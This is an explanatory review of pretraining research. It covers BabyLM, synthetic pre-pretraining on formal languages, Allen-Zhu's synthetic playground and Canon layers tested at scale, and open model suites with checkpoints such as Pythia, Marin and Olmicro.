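The BabyLM challenge limits the amount of training text but leaves the language mostly unchanged. Its organizers announced it in December 2022 as a competition to train the best model on about as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on the first round, also presents it as a way to keep pretraining research affordable. In 2026, BabyLM supplies corpora of 100 million and 10 million words. Many early entries had between 10 million and 100 million parameters, according to Finke and colleagues.

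The challenge has been useful partly for its negative results. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both images and text beat the organizers' baselines. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that in the following round, no entry that learned through interaction outperformed the text-only entries. The 2026 paper also folds the image-and-text and interaction categories into the main tracks and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

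Child-directed speech may not be especially good training data. Earlier work had found that models trained on it could outperform models trained on the same amount of adult text. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Wikipedia in English, French and German, using two training objectives and three grammar tests, and found no consistent advantage.

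BabyLM models, like frontier models, learn from real text, which contains real facts and ambiguity. But their training data is limited to roughly the amount of language a child encounters, and frontier models are trained on many thousands of times as much. Findings about learning from scarce data may not hold when data is plentiful, and the work on artificial text below gives a likely example.

### Brackets before English

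Artificial text can also replace just the beginning of training. In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on artificial sequences before it sees any natural text. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used a procedure that later studies have largely followed:

1. A program writes strings in a formal language, which is a set of strings that obey exact rules.
2. A model with random starting weights learns to predict the next symbol in those strings, typically for 500 optimizer steps.
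3. Ordinary pretraining on natural text then begins from the resulting weights.
4. A comparison model skips the first two steps and begins ordinary pretraining from random weights, with the same text and settings.
5. A control model spends the 500 steps on extra natural text, in case any additional training would help.

The most effective language they found was k-Shuffle Dyck, which has *k* kinds of bracket. Every bracket that opens must close, but pairs of different kinds may cross:

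`([{])}`

Here the square brackets close while the curly brackets are still open. In the stricter language k-Dyck, pairs must nest, as in `([{}])`. Dependencies in human languages mostly nest, though they cross in a few constructions, for instance in Swiss German.

A model with a billion parameters reached a certain loss after training on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. When it trained on brackets first, it reached the same loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total, or 33% fewer. About 30 million tokens of brackets had replaced half a billion tokens of web text. In smaller runs, training on far more brackets than the best amount made the later results worse.

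Hu and colleagues cited several results to argue that the brackets had given the model a bias towards the hierarchical structure of grammar. Random strings raised the later loss. Strings that copied k-Shuffle Dyck's frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples, but not its rule, gave worse results than k-Shuffle Dyck itself. After training on English, the half of the attention heads that had mattered most for brackets still mattered more than a random half. Scores also rose on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability ("Only Bill would ever complain" against "Even Bill would ever complain").

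One of their results does not fit this account well. BLiMP scores also rose after a first training stage on strings that repeat themselves, such as `123123`, even though these strings have no hierarchy and training on them did not improve the loss.

### Which benefits survive scale?

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the experiment with models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters. The models again trained on artificial text for 500 steps, which came to about 1.05 billion tokens because the batches were larger, and then on 21 billion to 100 billion tokens of natural text. The natural text came in four mixtures, one purely from the web and three with some code and mathematics.

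At the three smaller model sizes, starting with brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks of reading, science, common sense and word prediction by 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points. The control with extra natural text gained almost nothing. In two 3-billion-parameter runs that continued to 100 billion tokens, the benefit persisted at every training length tested. On one mixture, Marin, the model that began with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the comparison model scored 62.0 after 84 billion, so brackets reduced the training needed by at least 21 billion tokens. The reduction was smaller on the web-only mixture. On a third mixture, OLMo3, the 3-billion-parameter model gained nothing, and the team could not explain why.

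At 7 billion parameters, the average gain fell to 0.6 points. This might mean that larger models benefit less, but the 7-billion-parameter model was also trained on only a third as many tokens per parameter, and its largest gain, 1.0 point, came at the end of the run. The largest model was tested on only one mixture, with one seed per condition. It is unclear whether any gain would remain after the trillions of tokens in a frontier run.

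### Grammar or lookup?

The evidence for the grammar explanation was weaker. BLiMP scores rose in 9 of the 12 combinations of model size and mixture, but the average gain was larger than its variation between checkpoints in only one. In half of the combinations, brackets helped at the last checkpoint but hurt on average over the second half of training, or the reverse. Averaged over all 12 combinations, the published BLiMP gains were about 0.7 points from brackets and about 0.6 from the control, extra natural text. This small difference is stronger evidence against the explanation, because it should be larger if brackets taught grammar in particular.

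Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that the model learns to retrieve things from far back in the text. To close a bracket correctly, it has to find the matching opening bracket, however many symbols lie between. They tested this with other artificial tasks. The figures below are changes relative to models of the same size (3 billion parameters) that skipped the first stage, averaged over the four mixtures. The last column is the change in loss on passages that repeat an earlier list of nouns, so a negative number is an improvement.

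| First-stage task | Benchmarks | BLiMP | Repeated-list loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers that identify each pair | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automata: grids whose cells change by a fixed local rule | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Set: delete duplicates, so `1 2 2` becomes `1 2` | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The cellular automata have no grammar or nesting, yet they worked about as well as brackets, so a nested language is unnecessary. The Set task, which did serious damage, can be solved by keeping a running record of which symbols have appeared, without finding any particular earlier position.

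The evidence for retrieval is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence against grammar. In the table, BLiMP scores rise and fall with retrieval. The repeated-list loss covers the whole passage, including words the model cannot copy, so it partly measures ordinary prediction. In the web-only run at 100 billion tokens, the benchmark gain was 1.6 points even though retrieval was very slightly worse.

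### Music, proteins and random numbers

A second study from September 2026, *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026), compared a wider range of first-stage data on a much smaller model. It used the GPT-2 small architecture and BabyLM's English, Dutch and Chinese text. The first-stage data came from cellular automata, piano music, protein sequences, random numbers or a probabilistic grammar extracted from parsed newspaper articles. Another condition used English Wikipedia.

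Music, the grammar and the simpler of two sets of automata helped most. With the best of them, reaching the same loss took only about 60% of the usual number of tokens. The grammar helped as much when its words were equally common as when they followed Zipf's law, which is another reason not to give much weight to matching word frequencies.

None of the non-language sources came close to Wikipedia, even though Wikipedia covered only one of the three languages. The lower losses did not reliably improve scores on linguistic benchmarks, including those for syntax. Wikipedia raised the scores by a little over one point.

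This appears to contradict the larger study, in which brackets beat extra natural text. The amount of text probably explains much of the difference. Wikipedia adds a great deal to a corpus of a few hundred million tokens, but a further 5% of the same web mixture adds little to a run of 21 billion, so it is easier for artificial data to beat.

### What a head start shows about resemblance

A transfer benefit shows only that the first stage left the weights in a better starting position than random initialization. It doesn't measure how closely the artificial data resemble language. Veitsman and colleagues found that training first on random numbers, which contain nothing to learn beyond their range and frequencies, slightly lowered the later loss. They suggest that even a very simple adjustment to the starting weights may help. Hu and colleagues had found that random strings did harm, but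 the two results are hard to compare because Hu and colleagues carried over all the weights, while Veitsman and colleagues reset the embeddings between stages.

Better-conditioned weights probably don't explain all of the benefit, since the gain from random numbers was small and the reuse of particular attention heads suggests that something learned also contributes. A sharper test would scramble the weights within each layer after the first stage. This would preserve their sizes but destroy any mechanism they had formed, so any remaining benefit could not come from shared structure.

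Even a shared mechanism may be very general. Piano pieces repeat themes, automata repeat a rule, and stories repeat names, so a network that has learned to look things up in one has a head start on the others. The data may or may not share anything with language beyond this one operation. The benefit of brackets also depended on web text, and it nearly vanished when Yamaguchi and colleagues pretrained on code and mathematics alone.

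Transfer is an indirect test of whether artificial data can stand in for natural text. Training on piano music first helps a model learn English, but researchers couldn't use the music to study how a model learns that Paris is in France. An experiment on a stand-in has to give the same result as it would on natural text, which can be checked by running it on both, as Cagnetta and colleagues did with their scaling exponents.

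## Can small artificial tasks predict which architectures work at scale?

Researchers can also run the same comparison of architectures on artificial tasks and on natural text. They would like to compare designs on small networks, much as developers rank datasets with small proxy models, and then train only the best one at large scale. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu (2025) built a set of artificial tasks for this, called the synthetic pretraining playground. A follow-up trained the same kinds of model on web text, with up to 8 billion parameters, and the designs that did best in the playground mostly did best there too. Allen-Zhu also claims that the playground is a better way to judge architectures than real pretraining, but that claim is harder to defend.

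### One skill per task

In the playground, a network starts from random weights and trains on one task and nothing else.

| Task | Skill | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow a chain of links for up to 8 or 16 steps |
| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything that an item depends on, in a valid order |
| Capo | Knowledge storage | Memorize up to 2 million invented biographies, each seen 100 times |
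| Mano | Knowledge manipulation | Work out expressions such as (5 × 9) + (3 − 8) modulo 23, using memorized arithmetic tables |
| Lano | Hierarchical structure | Produce valid sentences of a context-free grammar, some of them hundreds of tokens long |

Depo is the multi-hop task, a hop being one step along the chain. Each sample describes a ring of nodes as a shuffled list of links, then asks which node lies a given number of steps further on. Here is a ring of five nodes in the format of Allen-Zhu's extended abstract (2025), with letters as node names and plain words in place of the marker tokens:

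```
E C   A D   C A   B E   D B
3 steps from A:  E
1 step from C:   A
```

Each pair is a link, so `E C` means that C follows E. Three steps from A lead to D, then B, then E. The model has to output E immediately. If it could write down D and B first, the problem would become three easy lookups. Real samples have up to 375 nodes, and in the harder version each node's name takes 5 to 7 tokens.

### Why a smaller model can show more

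Academic studies often compare architectures by training models of about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. When Allen-Zhu did this, changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 points on one standard benchmark and 9 on another, while the differences between architectures were often only 1 or 2 points. The models also scored 30–36% on simple two-hop questions, where guessing gives 33%. If every model is guessing, these scores can't show which architecture is better at two-hop reasoning.

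Web text contains few multi-step problems, so a model of this size never learns to solve them well enough to show what its architecture can do. The playground supplies unlimited examples of a single skill and mixes easy ones with hard ones, so a network can learn one-hop problems, then two-hop, then three-hop. On most tasks the largest networks have 12 layers and a width of 768, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Even at this size, one architecture can score 90% where another scores 5%, a gap that a different random seed is unlikely to explain. For every task except Capo, Allen-Zhu compared architectures at four model sizes and three difficulty levels, with several learning rates, so a ranking does not depend on one lucky run.

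A playground run takes 10 to 128 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 7,000 hours on the faster H200.

All architectures get the same limited number of training steps, so the scores measure how quickly an architecture learns a skill when examples are plentiful. An architecture with a low score might still learn the skill with more training.

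### Canon layers

The playground's main product is the Canon layer, a small addition to a network. An induction head, which continues repeated patterns, normally needs two attention layers. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" comes up again, the position of the first "Ada" cannot store which word came next, because attention cannot use later words. The model therefore uses a whole attention layer to copy "Ada" one word forward, into the position of "Lovelace", so that a second layer can find it there when processing the later "Ada".

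A Canon layer moves it directly. If $h_t$ is the vector that represents token $t$ at some point in the network, the layer replaces it with

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and the weights $w_0, \dots, w_3$ are learned. The layer adds to each vector a weighted sum of itself and the three vectors before it. The weights are the same at every position in the text. Engineers call this operation a short convolution.

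Allen-Zhu places Canon layers at up to four points in each layer of the network: before attention (A), inside it (B), before the part that processes each token separately (C), and inside that part (D). In models of 1.3 billion parameters or more, using all four adds at most about 0.15% to the parameter count.

In the playground, a standard Transformer scored close to zero on 4-hop questions in the 8-hop version of Depo, while one with Canon layers answered more than half of the 8-hop questions correctly. Saving one attention layer cannot account for this difference. Canon layers in the first block alone produced only a small part of the gain, and in some runs Canon layers did not speed up learning of one-hop questions but greatly sped up learning of deeper ones. Allen-Zhu argues that the links between neighbouring tokens help training signals from hard questions reach earlier tokens and lower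 layers, which can then prepare what is needed to answer those questions. The results for the first block and for question depth fit this explanation, but neither tests it directly.

Canon also changed the ranking of linear models, which are rivals to the Transformer. A Transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, so each new token costs more as the text gets longer. A linear model compresses the text into a memory of fixed size, here a matrix $S_t$. Gated linear attention (GLA) lets the old memory fade and adds the new token's value $v_t$ under its key $k_t$:

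$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^\top$$

Gated DeltaNet (GDN) first looks up what the memory already returns for that key, then writes only the correction:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

In both GLA and GDN, $\alpha_t$ controls how quickly stored information fades, and in GDN $\beta_t$ sets how strongly new information is written. A third design, Mamba2, has a more elaborate update. GLA was the weakest of the three in the playground until Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to all of them. With Canon layers, GLA matched or beat Mamba2 on most tasks and came close to GDN. The linear models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than Transformers, but they handled only 4 reasoning hops, compared with 8 or 16 for Transformers with Canon layers.

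### Sixty-four large runs

Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (2025), reports the test at scale. The paper came out in November 2026 but is dated December 9, 2025, by which time the code and results were public. It covers 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, all trained from scratch on Nemotron-CC, a filtered and partly rewritten web corpus. A few of the smallest models were trained on 2 trillion tokens and the rest on 1 trillion. Sixteen runs compared a Llama-style Transformer with and without Canon, and the other 48 compared GLA, GDN and Mamba2. The models in each pair were trained on the same text in the same order.

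A new design can look better only because the baseline was trained with a badly chosen learning rate. To avoid this, Allen-Zhu searched a wide range of rates, trained every model in full at the best two or three, and used the same rates with and without Canon. An 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000, so repeating runs with other random seeds was too expensive. The standard Transformer was a strong baseline, scoring 2.5 points higher at 8 billion parameters than Nvidia's model trained on the same corpus with the same budget.

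The table shows the average score on 13 standard benchmarks and the score on one of them, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of knowledge and problem solving. Each pair of figures gives the score without Canon, then with it.

| Transformer | Benchmark average | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
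| 3 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

Models with Canon scored higher on the benchmark average in all eight comparisons at equal learning rates, and in each setting the worst run with Canon beat the best run without it. This consistency partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs with different random seeds.

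The last column shows how much earlier the Canon model first reached the final MMLU score of the model without Canon. MMLU moves by 2 or 3 points between checkpoints, so using the first crossing tends to overstate Canon's lead. The effect is small at 8 billion parameters, where smoothing the curve gives a lead of 25–28% and moving the target score by a point in either direction gives 26–34%. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, smoothing can cut the lead from 37% to 21%. However, the learning rate shrinks towards the end of a run, which usually improves a model. The standard Transformer had completed that phase and the Canon model had not, which biases the comparison against Canon.

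The saving can't be attributed to the Canon layers alone. The Canon models also applied rotary position encoding, the usual way of giving a Transformer information about each token's position, to only a quarter of the dimensions, and the large runs did not test the two changes separately.

For the linear models, Allen-Zhu first gave all three the same memory size and the same split of parameters, and in GLA and GDN shrank a gate that had taken up a third of the recurrent layer. All three already contained a short convolution at position B, so Canon was an addition at the other three. These are their benchmark averages:

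| Parameters | GLA | GDN | GLA with Canon | GDN with Canon | Mamba2 with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 58.1 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 67.2 |

With Canon, GDN's lead over GLA disappears or shrinks to 0.2 points, except on MMLU, where GDN kept a lead of 1.0 point at 8 billion parameters and 1.3 at 3 billion. Gaps of 0.2 points or less mean little without repeated seeds, but the training losses show a similar pattern. GLA's loss stayed above GDN's without Canon and nearly matched it with Canon. Allen-Zhu infers that GDN's more elaborate update had mostly been mixing neighbouring tokens. That would explain the near-tie, though two different mechanisms can also reach the same score.

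### Two weaknesses behind good averages

On these averages, the linear models look slightly better than Transformers. At 8 billion parameters, GLA and GDN with Canon beat the Transformer with Canon. Allen-Zhu then gave the same models two very simple tests.

The one-hop test states the birth years of five people in sentences such as "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]" and scatters these sentences through unrelated Wikipedia text. The model must give the first person's birth year. Without the Wikipedia text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, Transformers scored at least 99.5%, while linear models scored as low as 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters and 95–98% at 8 billion. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model scored above 73.3%. The best linear model with 8 billion parameters scored 68.2%, while both Transformers of that size scored above 97%.

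GDN with Canon and the Transformer with Canon had similar benchmark averages, 67.9 and 67.1. But with 2,000 background tokens, GDN with Canon found the birth year 68.2% of the time and the Transformer with Canon found it 98.2% of the time.

Limited memory is an unlikely cause, because each block of the 8-billion-parameter linear models holds about a million numbers in memory, far more than five names and years require. The question comes last, so a linear model has to learn to retain such facts before the question identifies the relevant ones, whereas a Transformer can still access the earlier text. The standard benchmarks miss this problem because they mostly test knowledge stored in the weights, where linear models are strong. A popular retrieval test also misses it, because it hides a sentence about a "special magic number" that a model can easily single out.

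The two-hop test gives the birth years of three people, pairs each of them with a new person born in the same year, and asks when one of the new people was born. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. Without background text, the whole problem takes only about 100 tokens, but even then every model except the 8-billion-parameter Transformers scored within 5 points of guessing. Those Transformers scored about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Including three worked examples in the prompt made no noticeable difference.

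The model has to name the year without writing down the intermediate person. A model that reasons in writing could split the question into two lookups, and these models do single lookups almost perfectly over short texts. The result concerns what a network can do in one step, without written reasoning, after ordinary pretraining. Allen-Zhu advises developers to put simple multi-hop examples into pretraining data early, but the 64 runs did not test that advice.

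### Which predictions came first?

Allen-Zhu published the first version of Part 4.1 in May 2025. It already reported that Canon improves Transformers, that GLA with Canon is at least comparable to Mamba2, and that linear models are worse at retrieval and multi-hop reasoning. The Transformer models from the large runs came out in July 2025, and the results for linear models came out that December.

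The evidence that the small result came before the large one is weaker for the most striking prediction, that GLA with Canon would match GDN. The playground experiments on GDN appeared only in the second version, after NeurIPS had accepted the first. The extended abstract for that conference mentions both those experiments and the large runs, so the dated public versions don't establish that the small result came first.

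Part 4.2 introduced the smaller gates in GLA and GDN, and was the first part to report the size of the token saving and that 8-billion-parameter models still mostly fail at two hops. Allen-Zhu first found the smaller gates useful in the playground, but did not publish those runs or the follow-up runs at 1 to 3 billion parameters that compared the smaller gates with the original ones.

The large runs contradicted one prediction from Part 4.1, where Allen-Zhu concluded that adding Canon layers never hurts a linear model. Mamba2 with 1.3 billion parameters scored 2.3 points lower on MMLU with Canon layers than without them, and it trailed throughout the second half of training. Allen-Zhu calls this a genuine regression.

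### Outside tests

Allen-Zhu, the only author of both papers, designed the playground, developed Canon in it, ran the large comparison, and wrote the one-hop and two-hop tests. This raises the risk that choices on one side unconsciously favoured the other. Others can check much of the work, since the code, the results and the 16 Transformers are public, but the weights of the 48 linear models are not. Other groups' retrieval tests also support the gap between Transformers and linear models. On Just Read Twice, a set of questions about short supplied passages, the Transformer with Canon led the best linear model by about 3 points at every size.

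The most useful independent evidence comes from *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab that uses Canon at position B as a baseline for its own design. In a Transformer with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, Canon lowered perplexity on unseen text from 11.71 to 11.50. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) A slightly wider network with more parameters but no Canon reached only 11.67. Canon also raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 58.3 to 58.9, but a difference that small could be due to the random seed.

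At 300 million parameters, perplexity fell again, but the benchmark average dropped slightly. Most of the perplexity gain also disappeared when the team added QK-norm, which rescales attention's inputs and is used in many recent open models. This may happen only when position B is used alone. Allen-Zhu's Transformers with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters also used QK-norm, and adding Canon layers at all four positions still raised their scores.

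Sieberling and colleagues also confirmed a finding from the playground that Mamba2 depends on its built-in convolution much more than GDN does. Removing the convolution raised Mamba2's perplexity from 19.30 to 20.26 and GDN's only from 18.75 to 18.93.

Forgather's *Canon Layer Experiments*, a page of software documentation, reports a much smaller replication with 4-million-parameter models on TinyStories. Using all four Canon positions together lowered the loss from 1.301 to 1.226, but position B alone lowered it further, to 1.215. In the playground, the benefits of the four positions had added up. Because these models are so small and the gap between the two versions is so narrow, the result is only a reason to test the positions again.

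### Is the playground the better judge?

Allen-Zhu planned to check the playground's results against real pretraining, but came to argue that the playground is closer to being the standard for checking real pretraining. The best argument for this is the history of Canon. In pretraining runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Canon's benefit was mostly smaller than the noise between seeds, and a careful researcher could have dropped the idea. The benefit was clear in the playground, and runs on at least ten times as much text confirmed it. Allen-Zhu cannot say whether the extra text or the better corpus made the difference.

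But Sieberling and colleagues point out that Primer, a 2021 project that searched for better architectures using real language modelling, had already found that short convolutions at position B make training more efficient. Their own runs show that perplexity can reveal a gain that is hard to see in benchmark averages. Perplexity can also miss a weakness. All the 8-billion-parameter linear models had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the standard Transformer, yet retrieved birth years less reliably. The one-hop test, which is run on models pretrained on ordinary text, detects that weakness. It separated Transformers from linear models even at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Some of the problems Allen-Zhu attributes to real pretraining therefore come from the usual benchmarks.

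The argument is weakest for multi-hop reasoning. Transformers are far ahead of linear models on this in the playground, but in the large runs nearly all models do no better than guessing, and only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers show a slight sign of the predicted advantage. Allen-Zhu takes this to mean that the playground can reveal a difference that real pretraining misses. That may well be true, but the reason to trust the playground is that large runs confirmed its other predictions, and none has confirmed this one. A sharp difference on an artificial task shows that one architecture learns that task faster from abundant examples, but it doesn't show how much that advantage helps on web text, where such examples are rare.

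In these successes, the small tasks also predicted only the direction of an effect, not its size. Canon doubled or quadrupled the number of hops a Transformer could handle in the playground, and added about one point to its benchmark average at scale. Sieberling and colleagues tested their own design, a convolution whose weights depend on the input. On an existing set of small diagnostic tasks, a plain Transformer averaged 0.71, one with a fixed convolution 0.79 and one with their convolution 0.82. The three ranked in the same order by perplexity at 1.8 billion parameters, but the fixed convolution supplied about three quarters of the total gain on the small tasks and about half on real text.

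Small tasks therefore look like a good way to choose which designs to test at scale, but nearly all the evidence so far concerns one idea, mixing neighbouring tokens. Neither of Allen-Zhu's papers lists designs that outperformed others in the playground and then failed at scale, so nobody can work out how often this happens.

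## What do fully open models with saved checkpoints make possible?

Few research groups can pay for sixty-four large pretraining runs, but anyone can study somebody else's run if the developer released enough of it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek are open-weight models, while Pythia, OLMo and Marin are open source. Nvidia's Nemotron falls in between because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of its training data.

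Research on training needs more than weights, data and code. A fully open model also comes with the order in which it read the data and with checkpoints from along the way. Ideally there are repeat runs too, differing only in the random seed. Each item makes a different question answerable:

- With the training data, a researcher can count how often a fact or sentence occurs in the corpus.
- The data order reveals what the model had read by a given step. Pythia's models stopped after 300 billion tokens of a 334-billion-token corpus, so a count over the whole corpus can overstate what they saw.
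- With the code and hyperparameters, someone else can repeat the run and change one thing. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo-2-1B with their experiments mixed into the data, and the original model served as a control they did not have to train.
- Checkpoints show when a skill appeared.
- Repeated seeds show whether a result comes from the training recipe or from the luck of one run.

### From Pythia to Marin

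In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a set of language models in eight sizes. The models were all trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, with the data in the same order. The group also trained each size a second time on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. This gave a controlled comparison, because only the data differed within each pair. Removing duplicates had no clear benefit for language modelling, which contradicted several earlier reports.

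Pythia is now dated. *Introducing Olmicro*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), points out that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU and can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Ai2 released Olmicro on November 30, 2026, to bring Pythia's approach to newer models. Pretraining the smallest of Olmicro's five models takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, so a university group could afford to repeat it.

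Olmicro isn't a straight replacement for Pythia, though. Its larger models were trained on more text, up to 5.07 trillion tokens against 423 billion for the smallest, so comparing model sizes also means comparing amounts of data. Four fifths of its layers are Gated DeltaNet, one of the linear designs that Allen-Zhu tested, and the rest use attention, so a circuit of attention heads found in Pythia may have no counterpart in Olmicro.

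Ai2's main series is larger. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 come with training data, code and checkpoints, and Ai2 has also released versions from successive stages of post-training. LLM360, another open project, released a 7-billion-parameter model called Amber in 2023 with 360 checkpoints, each matched to the training data that preceded it. Apertus, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, covers more than a thousand languages.

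Marin, now run by the nonprofit Open Athena, publishes its experiments while they are still in progress. It also publishes by-products that other developers usually keep private. For example, the team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to choose the data mixture for a recent large model, and *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) links to the results and code.

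Two of the Marin models below are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A model's "active" parameters are the ones that process a given token.

| Suite | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Useful for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 checkpoints per model, exact data order |
| PolyPythias (2025) | 14 to 410 million | 300 billion | Ten seeds at each of five sizes |
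| LLM360 Amber (2023) | 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | 360 checkpoints matched to data |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1 to 32 billion | 4 to 6 trillion | Checkpoints, plus models from each post-training stage |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | About 6 trillion | As for OLMo 2, with newer data |
| Apertus (2025) | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | Checkpoints, code, scripts that rebuild the data |
| Marin 8B (2025) | 8 billion | 12.75 trillion | A record of changes made during the run |
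| Marin Snowball (2026) | 67 billion, 2 billion active | 10 trillion | Over 100 post-trained versions with their data and code |
| Marin 535B (2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | Public forecast and live training logs |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.4 to 5.1 trillion | 1,707 checkpoints across five sizes |

### What checkpoints reveal

Researchers can see from a finished model that it does better on tasks whose key terms were common in its training data, but they need earlier checkpoints to see when this link formed. Using Pythia's checkpoints, Biderman and colleagues found that in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, the link appeared only after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training. It was largely absent in smaller models, so a team that studied only the 410-million-parameter model would have found little sign of it.

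They also found that a model is no more likely to memorize a passage that appears late in training than one that appears early. Memorized passages occurred at a steady average rate throughout the run, closely following a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur independently of one another. To test this, they needed the order of the training data as well as the model's weights.

Checkpoints also allow experiments. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of a training run from saved checkpoints, with most masculine pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones. The retrained models scored lower on a targeted measure of gender bias. Since the earlier part of training was identical, the change in pronouns probably explains the lower scores.

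How often a developer saves a model's weights limits what others can learn about its training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work on Pythia, which found that several circuits, including induction heads, form between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training, or roughly 1–3% of the way through the run, regardless of model size. Pythia's checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, with extra ones near the start, so several fall inside this window. If checkpoints had been saved only every 5% of the run, researchers could not have observed these circuits forming.

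In newer models, it is harder to interpret when a skill appears because the training data change during the run. Marin's retrospective on its 8-billion-parameter model describes several unplanned phases. At 3.78 trillion tokens, the team began lowering the learning rate and added higher-quality text. When it found that it had more time, it raised the rate again and switched to a different corpus. It lowered the rate for the second and final time at 11.1 trillion tokens. If a skill appears at 4 trillion tokens, the cause could be the better text, the lower learning rate or simply more training. Pythia's models were trained on one shuffled corpus throughout, which is a good reason to keep using them despite their age.

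### Ten runs of one recipe

Most of these suites contain only one run of each model. To see how much that matters, van der Wal and colleagues added nine new runs at each of five Pythia sizes. Each new run used different starting weights and a different data order, so a difference between two runs may come from either.

They measured how often two models of the same size chose the same answers on multiple-choice tests, using Cohen's kappa:

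$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onward. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Overall accuracy was nevertheless very similar across seeds.

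Learning also followed a similar timeline at every size and with almost every seed. Scores began to improve at around step 1,000, and measures of the linguistic information in the network's internal representations rose quickly until about step 10,000. A single run is therefore decent evidence of when a general ability develops, though not of whether a model of that kind will answer a particular question correctly.

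Two of the fifty runs were outliers, with sudden spikes in the loss and unusual final accuracy. Both were among the ten runs at 410 million parameters, the largest size tested. Relying on a single run is therefore risky, though there were too few runs to establish that larger models are less stable.

Accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every model size except 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues link this drop to saturation, in which a network's representations have too few dimensions for its output layer. Findings about late training in a 14-million-parameter model may therefore reflect a problem that large models don't have.

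No PolyPythias run is large enough to test the term-frequency result, which appeared only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Another group had trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, each on 210 billion tokens, but had not released the checkpoints when PolyPythias came out.

### Why comparing finished models misleads

A cheaper approach is to compare the many models already published, recording each one's size, architecture and data and looking for whatever predicts high scores. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) explains why this often fails. Newer model families have newer architectures, but over the same years developers also tuned their training data towards benchmark tasks. Either change could explain why newer families need much less compute than older ones to reach a given benchmark score. Both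 changes coincide with later release dates, and without a record of the data no statistical adjustment can separate their effects.

One attempted remedy is to fine-tune all the models on material relevant to the test before comparing them. This narrows the advantage of models that had already seen such material, but the comparison then measures how readily a model adapts rather than what it learned in pretraining.

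Few runs are documented well enough for a better analysis. A data mixture can have thousands of proportions, far more than the number of runs whose proportions have been published. Pooling several model families gives a larger sample, but the same change may help one family and hurt another, in which case the average effect describes neither.

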